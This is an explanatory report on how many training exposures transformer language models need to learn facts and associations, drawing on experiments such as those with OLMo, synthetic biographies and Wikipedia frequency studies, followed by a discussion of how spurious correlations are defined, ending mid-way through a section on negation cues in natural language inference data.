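# How few examples a transformer needs to learn an association, and what this means for spurious correlations in training data

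## What it means for a transformer to learn an association

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, usually of text, and outputs predictions about it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Like other neural networks, a transformer learns from examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions fit the training data better. A transformer's sample efficiency is how much it learns from each example.

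Learning from few examples is useful when the examples are right, but a model can also learn links that hold in its training data by accident or because somebody planted them. Such a link is called a spurious correlation if it holds in the data although one thing does not determine the other. For example, if the only ten documents in a corpus that mention a certain town are all crime reports, the town's name may come to raise the probability of words about crime. How many examples a model needs to learn a spurious correlation depends a good deal on what "learn" means and how examples are counted, so those definitions come first.

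### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The vocabularies they describe contain 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100, which mix in information from the surrounding text. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" should get most of the probability.

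The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a form of classification. Just as a spam filter sorts an email into one of two classes, a language model sorts the text so far into one of tens of thousands, one for each possible next token. The mathematics of simple classifiers therefore also applies to the output of a language model, and the last part of this section relies on that.

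During training, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives 1.2. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The developer chooses a learning rate, which scales the step. Developers normally average the gradient over a batch of examples, so a single document contributes only part of any step.

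### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

A model can learn an association at three stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest. Chang and Bergen report that the models they cover were pretrained on corpora of 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, using 100,000 to 4 million tokens per step for 100,000 to 1 million steps. Developers avoid repeating examples in this stage when they can, so a sentence that occurs once in the corpus may contribute to only one update, along with thousands of other sentences.

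Fine-tuning continues the same gradient descent on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that this dataset typically contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They warned that a model has more room to exploit spurious correlations the more expressive it is and the narrower its training data.

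Batch sizes differ as much as the datasets do. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with batches of 8 or 16 examples. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, with batches of 2,048 sequences. One document supplies an eighth of the averaged gradient in a batch of 8, and about a two-thousandth in a batch of 2,048. Modern optimisers rescale gradients, so the amount the model learns from a document does not differ by the same ratio. Still, when Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 to 128, each encounter with a new fact raised its probability more, though the gain also faded faster. The number of examples that suffices in fine-tuning is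 therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how many are needed in pretraining.

The third place is the prompt, the text that a user gives a finished model. Brown and colleagues put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into GPT-3's prompt and found that the model could often continue the pattern. They called this in-context learning. It involves no gradient step and leaves the weights unchanged, so an association that comes from the prompt is lost when the prompt is removed. Whether this counts as learning is debatable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, describes the process as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining, while Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave the question open. Below, "training" means pretraining or fine-tuning, and includes the prompt only where stated.

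### Three grades of having learned something

In this report, an association is a learned link through which the presence of a cue in the input raises the probability the model gives to some output. This definition is deliberately weak, since it doesn't require the output to become the most likely one, or even a likely one, or the model to have anything resembling understanding.

An experiment by Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, shows how weak an association is. They invented countries and their capitals, made each capital famous for a real animal (Copperton, the capital of Andoria, for its lions), and fine-tuned language models on sentences stating these facts, with ten wordings of each. After "The capital city of Andoria is", the ratio of the right city's probability to a wrong city's was high. But the ratio of the right city's probability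 after "is" to its probability after "is not" was close to 1. The models had learned little more than an association between the two names, since they gave "Copperton" roughly the same probability whether the sentence affirmed the fact or denied it.

Chang and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a model can acquire a fact. They inserted passages about fictional entities into OLMo's pretraining data, then tested the model with incomplete sentences. At the lowest level, the model can complete a sentence identical to one in the passage, such as one saying that the government of Mars underwent reform under "Zorgon's leadership". At the next level, it can complete a paraphrase of that sentence with the same words. At the highest level, it can complete a new sentence whose ending follows only from combining several sentences of the passage. They measured the log probability of the missing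 words, which rises long before the model would produce those words unprompted.

All three measures jumped right after the model trained on a passage, most for the verbatim sentences, less for the paraphrases and least for the new combinations. When the team varied the wording of the passage between encounters, the gap between verbatim and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared.

A model can score high at one grade and still fail at another. In the experiment with the invented countries, LLaMA 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, answered 100% of simple questions, such as which animal Copperton is famous for. It answered only 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The version with 70 billion weights did no better, at 35.0%, though Zhang and colleagues trained it differently, adjusting only a small set of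 added weights.

They then tried a second kind of training text, which never states the fact outright. Such a passage might give several cities a colour each and add that the capital of Andoria has the colour green, so that the right city appears with the country no more often than the wrong ones do. The 8-billion-weight model now scored 92.5% on the two-fact questions. The synthetic dataset had only twenty pairs of facts, but the contrast is too large for that to explain, and it suggests that ordinary declarative sentences teach a shallow link first because that link is already enough to predict the next word.

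A model's score also depends on whether it gets the information through fine-tuning or in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences from an existing set of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, using sentences in which the name came before the description. When they then asked the model to pick the name given the description, its accuracy was near zero. It favoured names that had been answers during training, regardless of the description. When they put the whole training set in the prompt instead, the same model got nearly everything right.

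Fine-tuning alone did, however, do better than chance on a richer dataset, where other facts about the same entities also pointed to the reversed statement. Both methods largely failed a test that required drawing every possible inference about a category from a single statement of what it belonged to.

The lower grades of learning matter most for spurious correlations, because a link that the model can't use for two-step inference can still change its answer whenever the cue appears. Evidence that a model failed to "really learn" a fact from a few sentences therefore doesn't show that those sentences left its behaviour unchanged.

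### Exposures, distinct examples, count and share

The claim that a model learned an association from ten examples is ambiguous. An exposure is one training update on text containing the association, so ten exposures may come from ten different texts or from one text repeated ten times. Chang and colleagues tested both by inserting a passage ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time, and compared these with a single insertion. Repeating the identical text produced the larger immediate gain at every grade, but the model also lost that gain faster, and by the end of the run the two methods gave about the same result.

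In fine-tuning, the number of exposures usually exceeds the number of examples, because training passes over the dataset more than once. Lampinen and colleagues generally trained for 200 to 1,000 steps with 8 or 16 examples per step, which amounts to 1,600 to 16,000 examples, counting repeats. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, that would mean 1.6 to 16 passes, so a paper that reports only the size of its dataset would understate the number of exposures by about that factor. Examples in a prompt are not exposures in this sense, because they don't update the model's weights.

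An association's count is the absolute number of training examples that carry it, and its share is their fraction of all the training data. Jurafsky and Martin describe a million tweets of which 100 are about a certain company's pies, so the count is 100 and the share is 0.01%. Adding nine million tweets about other things would leave the count at 100 but reduce the share to 0.001%. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that a classifier that labels every one of the original million tweets "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate, so a model can have an excellent overall score however it handles the rare cases. In the OLMo experiment, each passage took up one of 2,048 sequences once every hundred steps, a share of about one in 205,000. Whether learning depends on the count or the share is an empirical question. It matters because developers can reduce a bad example's share by adding good data, but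 they have to find the example to lower its count.

### One cue and one weight

The smallest system in which one can watch an association form has one cue and one weight. Logistic regression, the classifier with which Jurafsky and Martin introduce these ideas, needs only the following. Let x be the cue's value, 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Let y be the label, 1 or 0, and let w be the weight that links them. The model's predicted probability that the label is 1 is

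p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

and after each example the gradient step changes the weight to

new w = w + learning rate × (y − p) × x.

The weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the label minus the predicted probability, and the cue's value. In this example, the learning rate is 1 and w starts at 0, so the cue has no effect at first and the model gives each label a probability of one half. The model then trains on three examples that all contain the cue and have label 1.

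| Example | Probability before | Label minus probability | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

Three examples take the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.76. Each one moves the weight less than the one before, because the error (y − p) shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. A fourth example of the same kind would add 0.24 to the weight. If the fourth example instead has the cue but label 0, the error is −0.76 and the weight drops to 0.41, below its value after the first example. The rule therefore moves the weight more for a surprising example than for an expected one, without a separate mechanism for surprise. An example without the cue has x = 0 and does not move the weight.

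The number of examples needed depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same three examples bring the probability only to 0.54, and it takes about 34 such examples to reach 0.76.

Jurafsky and Martin work through one learning step on a positive film review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. All the weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the step, the weight for positive words is 0.15 and the weight for negative words is 0.10, so both now favour a positive verdict. The step raises the weight of every feature present in proportion to its value, and only later examples can separate the features that predict the verdict from those that happened to be there.

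The rule has the same form when there are many possible outputs. Each pairing of a cue with a token has its own weight. The weight for the token that actually came next rises by the learning rate times one minus that token's probability, and the weights for the other tokens fall in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that 30,000 tokens start out equally likely and the learning rate is again 1. The first example multiplies the right token's probability by about 2.7, which still leaves it under 1 in 10,000. The association now exists by the definition given earlier, but nobody reading the model's output would notice it. The probability is just under 9% after eight examples and passes one half on the eleventh. The weight climbs at a fairly even pace throughout, so an association that seems to appear suddenly in the model's output can in fact have been learned steadily.

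Logistic regression is only a guide to what happens in a transformer. A logistic regression model is given its cues, whereas a neural network has to form its own internal representation of a cue, and how well it has already done so presumably affects how few examples it needs. Different kinds of association can also sit in different parts of the network. When Zhang and colleagues undid the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer, they found the shallow links between words mainly in the middle layers, and the links that supported inference in the lowest third.

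Most importantly, a transformer uses the same weights for many associations, so an update for one text also changes weights that serve others. In the one-weight model, text without the cue changes nothing, so a learned association lasts unless a contrary example appears. But Chang and colleagues found that once their invented facts stopped appearing, pretraining on other text was enough to erode the gains.

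## How many exposures it takes to learn a fact

Published counts of the exposures a language model needs to learn a fact range from one to about a thousand. Researchers mostly agree on how the learning proceeds, but their studies differ in what counts as learning, how much the wording of the fact varies, how far apart the exposures are and, for facts in real text, how exposures are counted. A count of one comes from measuring the probability of a phrase right after the model trains on it, while counts in the hundreds mostly come from asking the model questions.

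### A jump after each exposure, then a slow decay

The OLMo experiment by Chang and colleagues shows the mechanism most clearly, because they tested the model after every training step. Of 120 invented passages, they inserted 40 into the training data once, 40 as ten identical copies and 40 as ten paraphrases. For each passage, they tracked the log probability the model assigned to the missing words in 15 incomplete sentences.

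After an exposure, the log probability keeps rising for several steps because OLMo's optimiser carries part of each gradient over into the following steps. Chang and colleagues therefore measured the gain as the highest log probability within 50 steps minus the value just before the exposure. The first exposure to a passage gave the largest gain, and the later ones gave roughly equal gains. The rough equality fits the one-weight model, in which the weight rises at an even pace as long as the answer remains improbable.

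Between exposures the gain fades. Let R be the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak. Chang and colleagues found that R falls along a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For sentences taken word for word from the passage, a was 0.25 if the model had seen identical copies and 0.21 if it had seen paraphrases, so the model loses between a fifth and a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold. On the fitted line for paraphrased passages, about 58% of the gain is left after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000, and nothing after roughly 56,000. The gain fades more slowly for sentences that combine several facts, which also gain least from each exposure. For these, a was 0.20 with identical copies and 0.15 with paraphrases.

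If a fact comes back only after the line reaches zero, the model has lost the earlier gain and starts again, however long the training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the interval between an exposure and that point the learnability threshold, and they suggest that it explains why models do badly on facts that text seldom mentions. For the 7-billion-weight model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, they estimated the threshold from their fits at about 105 billion tokens for identical passages and 234 billion for paraphrased ones. In a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, a fact would then have to appear some 6 to 14 times, evenly spread, before its gains could accumulate. With the smaller batch of 128 sequences, the threshold shrank to about 3 billion tokens.

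These thresholds are extrapolations. The team tracked the fading gains for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended, while the threshold is 25,000 steps or more, and a small part of the gain could remain beyond it and still be consistent with the fit. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to vary with the type of fact and the number of related facts in the corpus. A single exposure did create an association in the weak sense defined earlier, but the team never looked at what the model would write, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exposure would have changed any answer.

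### From a higher probability to a right answer

The number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends heavily on the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right phrase starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and that each exposure, after forgetting, raises its natural log probability by 0.1. It then takes about 85 exposures to bring the probability to one half. If the test instead offers four options, and the right one starts 1 behind the leading option in log probability, 10 exposures bring it level. If forgetting halves the gain from each exposure, both counts double. The same steady learning therefore gives a count of 1, 10 or 85, depending on whether the criterion is any rise in probability, drawing level with the leading option or a probability of one half. An accidental association thus needs far fewer exposures to change a close choice than to make an unlikely phrase likely.

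*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully controlled measurement of how accuracy on questions about a fact changes with the number of exposures to it. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens, in the style of blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 360 million weights, at different rates for different models. They then tested each fact with five four-option questions that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 34% for facts absent from the training data. It rose steeply up to about 300 exposures, was almost flat near 1,000, and peaked at 96%.

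Accuracy climbs from the first few exposures and the curve bends at 300, so 300 isn't a threshold at which a model suddenly knows a fact. Starting accuracy also depends on the questions. With a second set of facts, about invented people with common names, the models scored 60% before any exposure and levelled off at around 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from text about real people with those names, or from flaws in the generated material.

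These models probably needed hundreds of exposures mainly because a small model with random initial weights gains little from each short document and has to gain a good deal before it reliably picks the right option. Forgetting between exposures is a less likely explanation. A run at this size lasted 4,600 steps, so 300 exposures means one about every 15 steps, or about 24 million tokens apart. That gap is much shorter than even the shortest threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated.

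The figure of 1,000 exposures also appears in *Physics of Language Models* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), but they were studying how much knowledge a model can hold. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and measured, in bits, how much the models had stored. For example, a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities is worth about 16 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their size, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures.

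A model packed with facts therefore reaches its capacity at 1,000 exposures per fact, and is already half full at 100. A few new facts in a model with spare capacity don't have to compete for space in this way. Gaber and colleagues treat the two results as consistent, and they roughly are, but the shared figure of 1,000 doesn't mean that every fact needs that many exposures.

The rest of the training data also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than models given 100 exposures to clean biographies. When a special token preceded every useful biography, models stored half as much after 100 exposures as they did without junk, rather than one-twentieth. Models can evidently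 learn from such a token which text is worth storing, without being told what it means.

### The same words or different ones

These counts weight every exposure equally, which is valid only if the wording varies enough. In an earlier experiment from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, then asked the same questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography in fixed wording, the models could recite the text but answered few of the questions correctly. Longer pretraining and larger models did not help.

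*Physics of Language Models* (2023), a follow-up on how models manipulate knowledge, reports a mean accuracy of 9.7% with one biography per person and more than 96.6% with five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Repeating a single wording, however many times, had not produced this improvement.

To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal representation of the name. This worked for models that had seen varied biographies. In models trained on one fixed text per person, the information was spread over the words of the whole biography. These models had linked the birthplace to the complete run of words that always came before it, so a question that contained the name but not the rest left out most of the cue.

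Two further results qualify this finding. When the team included questions about half of the people in the pretraining data, along with everyone's biographies, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each biography appeared in only one wording. Varying the wording of some people's biographies also improved the answers about people whose biographies had only one wording. The second result may explain why, unlike in these models, identical repetitions also raised the probability of paraphrased sentences in OLMo in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. OLMo had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, in which many entities appear in many wordings, and it may have learned from these to attach facts to names.

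Seeing a fact in one language can do very little to help a model answer questions about it in another. Gaber and colleagues trained a 360-million-weight model on English and Arabic, and compared how much an exposure in each language improved the answers in the other. An exposure in the other language counted for 0.9% as much as one in the same language, so it would take more than a hundred Arabic documents to match one English document. They then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, and found transfer between the copies indistinguishable from zero. The copies had the same grammar and content, which leaves the lack of shared tokens as the cause. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on two natural languages, an exposure in the other language counted for more, but still only 5.9% as much as one in the same language.

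### Counting exposures in real text

Invented biographies are also useful for counting exposures because, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out about a dataset of this kind, no attribute follows from any other, so a right answer has to come from recall. With real text, a model that has never read where a person with a Polish name was born can still guess Poland. Also, nobody knows exactly how often a given fact appears in a real corpus.

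Three papers from 2025 tried to relate a model's recall of a fact to how often the fact's two entities occur together in the training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues) trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million weights on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contain both entities. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues) trained twelve models, the largest with a billion weights, on an annotated copy of Wikipedia and counted chunks, the stretches of text that the model processes as one unit. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) used an existing OLMo model with 7 billion weights and counted documents in its pretraining corpus.

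All three found that models recall frequent facts more often, and none found a sharp boundary between known and unknown. In the study by Christoph and colleagues, the models had to rank the right statement above alternatives such as "The capital of Germany is Buenos Aires". They got 26% to 33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79% to 89% for facts with more. Christoph and colleagues summarise the whole relationship in a formula, where x is the number of matches:

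probability of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A larger α means that the model learns more from each exposure. For the best model, a LLaMA-type transformer with 360 million weights, α is 0.120. The formula then gives an accuracy of 12% with no matches, 19% with one, 34% with ten and 50% with about 110. The 12% accounts for lucky guesses and for facts the model learned from sentences the search missed. The formula underestimates accuracy at high match counts, giving 62% at 1,024 matches, where the model got 85% of the more frequent facts right. Still, it suggests that even a few exposures have a small effect on answers.

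Gottesman and colleagues found something similar with a harder test, in which the model had to produce the answer itself. They compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and looked at the facts that had appeared in the training data in between. Of the facts with 1 to 10 co-occurrences, the model newly learned 8%. It might have met some of these facts earlier, so the 8% doesn't cleanly measure learning from ten or fewer exposures. The models also lost facts they had known, including 5.2% of those with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, so frequent repetition doesn't fully prevent forgetting, at least in models of this size.

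Liu and colleagues asked 1,197 questions in each of 12 languages. At the last point in training they studied, about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recall. They also found the frequency cut-off in each language that best separated recalled facts from the rest, which was 108 documents in English.

The cut-offs depend more on how many questions the model gets right in a language than on how many exposures a fact takes, so the English figure of 108 is a poor estimate of the number of exposures a large model needs. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success for every fact would be right about 80% of the time, and the cut-off at 108 is right 82% of the time. In Arabic the best cut-off was 3,485, which works mainly by predicting failure for almost every fact. Nearly all its errors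 were facts that the model recalled from below the cut-off. In Spanish, where the model could draw on English facts with the same names, the cut-off was 12. English accuracy was also close to its final level after about an eighth of the training, when the model had seen only a fraction of each fact's documents.

### Whether such studies count too many exposures

Gaber and colleagues note that corpus studies, such as *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal and colleagues (2023), report much slower learning than controlled experiments do. They suggest this may be because researchers count text that mentions the entity without stating the fact. For example, an article on a rail strike in Paris may mention both France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. If only one in ten counted documents states the fact, a count of 1,000 represents 100 actual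 exposures.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of chunks containing both entities predicted recall better than the other measures they tried, including mentions of either entity alone and Wikipedia page views. Counting single entities evidently picks up a lot of text that doesn't help. Counting co-occurrences also overcounts, more so in a long document than in a sentence. Ambiguous names add further errors. When the team ran a case-insensitive search for every known alias of an entity, only 27% of the highest-ranked results at the greatest search depth were about the right entity, compared with at least 97% when they used their own annotations.

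String searches also miss indirect mentions, such as "the team" or "his hometown", which makes the count too low. Gottesman and colleagues detected 310 million of their 400 million mentions with a program that resolves such references, though other methods caught some of these too. A model may learn less from an indirect mention than from a direct one. Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, the model did better when more of the text named both entities directly.

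Overcounting alone doesn't seem large enough to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. The LLaMA-type model of Christoph and colleagues has as many weights as the models of Gaber and colleagues, and its fitted curve passes 50% at about 110 counted sentences. Most of the rise in the controlled curve also occurs in the low hundreds. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the counts of sentences in Wikipedia are in the same range as the exact counts of invented facts. Overcounting is a stronger objection to counts of single entities across the web.

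### Whether larger models need fewer exposures

The clearest evidence that size helps comes from OLMo. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure raised the log probability of a fact more in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion. The larger model also tolerated longer gaps between exposures. At the same stage of pretraining, its estimated limit was about 105 billion tokens for identical passages and 234 billion for paraphrased ones, compared with 40 billion and 13 billion for the smaller model. More pretraining didn't increase the gain per exposure, which was about the same after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

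For models below a billion weights, findings differ on which facts benefit from greater size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with under 1,024 matches in all four architectures they tried, two of which are transformers, but found no such trend for more frequent facts. Their formula estimates how many exposures, counted as matches, a model needs to reach 50%. The GPT-2-type model needs about 840 with 209 million weights and 320 with 355 million. The LLaMA type needs about 240 with 208 million and 110 with 360 million. By contrast, Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that occurred in at least 100 chunks and made little difference to rarer ones.

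The studies may conflict because they used different tests. A test that ranks a few statements can detect a small rise in the probability of a rare fact, but a test that requires the model to produce the answer detects no gain until that answer is more probable than every alternative. Larger models might therefore have improved on rare facts in both studies, even though only the ranking test detected it. Nobody has confirmed this, and the gains on rare facts that Christoph and colleagues report are small, at two to four percentage points.

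The comparison also depends on architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2-type models stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA-type models at 100 exposures, but in the Wikipedia study the LLaMA type did better. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap they found to the gated MLP, a component of the LLaMA design that they describe as less stable and harder to train. None of these experiments measured the gain per exposure in a model with more than 7 billion weights, so exposure counts for today's largest models are extrapolations.

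### The counts side by side

| Setting | Test of learning | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with 7 billion weights, invented passages (Chang and colleagues) | Any rise in the probability of the missing words | 1, though the gain then fades |
| Models with 360 million weights, invented facts in varied wording (Gaber and colleagues) | Four-option questions | Steep gains up to about 300, little more near 1,000 |
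| GPT-2-style models filled with biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Bits stored per weight | 100 for about half of capacity, 1,000 for all of it |
| One fixed biography per person (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Questions about people absent from fine-tuning | Repetition alone was not enough |
| GPT-2 and LLaMA types with 208 million to 360 million weights, Wikipedia (Christoph and colleagues) | Ranking the true statement first, 50% of the time | About 110 to 840 matching sentences, from the fitted formula |
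| OLMo with 7 billion weights, web text (Liu and colleagues) | Producing the answer in English | Best cut-off at 108 documents, a weak predictor |

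## When a correlation is spurious, and why the training loss cannot tell

In these experiments, the researchers wanted the models to learn the facts. But a gradient step raises the probability of whatever came next in the text, whether the link behind it is sound, accidental or planted. We need a definition of spuriousness to call some of the resulting associations mistakes, and the common definitions classify some ordinary cases differently.

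In a spurious correlation, the cue doesn't determine the answer, so the link between them can fail outside the training data. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer even when circumstances change. The standard example is an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Photographers mostly find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so the classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then mistakes a cow in a desert for a camel. The background is the cue, and the animal's shape is the core feature. A model that relies on the background instead of the shape has learned a shortcut.

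This definition joins a claim about causes to a claim about failure, and the two can come apart.

### Causes, shifts and counterfactuals

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that it arose by chance or that a third factor causes both variables. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Holding back the sea wouldn't darken the sky, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in this sense. It is also stable, so someone could keep predicting tides from moonlight indefinitely.

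Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that 44% treated a correlation as spurious if it fails on new data, while only 4% used a causal definition. Failure on new data is the practical harm, but the criterion is incomplete unless we specify which new data. Any correlation fails in some imaginable circumstances, so, as Bell and Wang point out, requiring correlations to hold in all possible circumstances would make every one of them spurious.

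A third account starts from a test that engineers already use. They change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let Z be the property that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

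f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is a property of a model, and an analyst still has to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a judgement about the particular use.

They describe two ways a non-causal link can get into data. One is confounding. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews also vote "helpful" more often, then positive tone will correlate with helpfulness votes. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts the score in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

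Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the causal structure, the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor when only the non-causal link changes. In one experiment, they arranged Amazon reviews so that a positive tone and a high helpfulness score agreed in only 30% of training cases. An ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than chance on test data where the two agreed in 80% of cases.

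However, nobody can check invariance from ordinary data, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that every invariant predictor must show, such as predictions that are independent of Z among examples with the same label. But *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of such independence conditions guarantees that a non-constant predictor is invariant.

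### Whether any single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a criterion that needs only counts. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, this means that

p(label | word) = 1/2 for every word.

Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word correlates with praise, but it can also follow "not" or appear in a sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment labels, but they are concerned with datasets meant to test or teach understanding.

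They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose the people who build a dataset draw examples from an unbiased pool, but discard an example with probability r whenever the word appears with a negative label. The probability of a positive label given the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 0.56 for r = 0.2 and approaches 1 as r does. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula, so more data from the same people leaves the bias where it was and only makes it easier to detect. If the word occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of those examples are positive, the test statistic is

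z = 2√n × (p̂ − 1/2).

A threshold of about z = 5 is strict enough for testing 28,000 words at once. At that threshold, a bias of r = 0.2 becomes detectable after about 2,000 occurrences. Gardner and colleagues ran a three-label version of the test on the roughly 28,000 words of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and found a very large number of deviations, even for words like "for" and "to". When they gave a fine-tuned model single words as input, the words most strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they note, so the effect within a full sentence could differ.

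Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy grammar that generates sentences like "the pizza was amazing". If the writers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label but doesn't affect it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentence's sentiment unchanged.

Conversely, a word can satisfy Gardner's criterion even though changing it reverses the label. Suppose half the positive sentences contain "was delicious" and half contain "wasn't disappointing", while the negative sentences are evenly split between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, so both satisfy the criterion, but changing either one reverses the label.

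For every word to be uninformative in this grammar, the writers would have to like both foods equally and negate exactly half of their sentences. No natural body of text is like that, so nearly every word will fail the criterion. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation is not sufficient, and that identifying the spurious words requires knowledge of the subject. This seems right, because word counts can show that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise, but not that only "amazing" expresses it.

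Eisenstein also suggests why the causal definition and the one based on failure usually agree. When circumstances change, most of a causal system tends to stay the same. For example, how often reviewers praise pizza may well vary between websites, but the meaning of "amazing" hardly changes.

### Three hard cases

The best-known disputed cue is the word "not" in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences in SNLI, a dataset for this task, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that their wording gave clues to the correct label. For example, one worker contradicted a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money" for them. A simple classifier could perform well without seeing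 the first sentence. In MultiNLI, a similar dataset, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 training examples, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

But a model that ignored "not" would be useless at this task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, given that the feature and label are both present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label when both are absent. For "not" and contradiction, necessity is high and sufficiency is low, so invariance to "not" is the wrong goal. The mistake is to predict contradiction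 from "not" without regard to the first sentence, which often gives the right label because of the crowd workers' habits.

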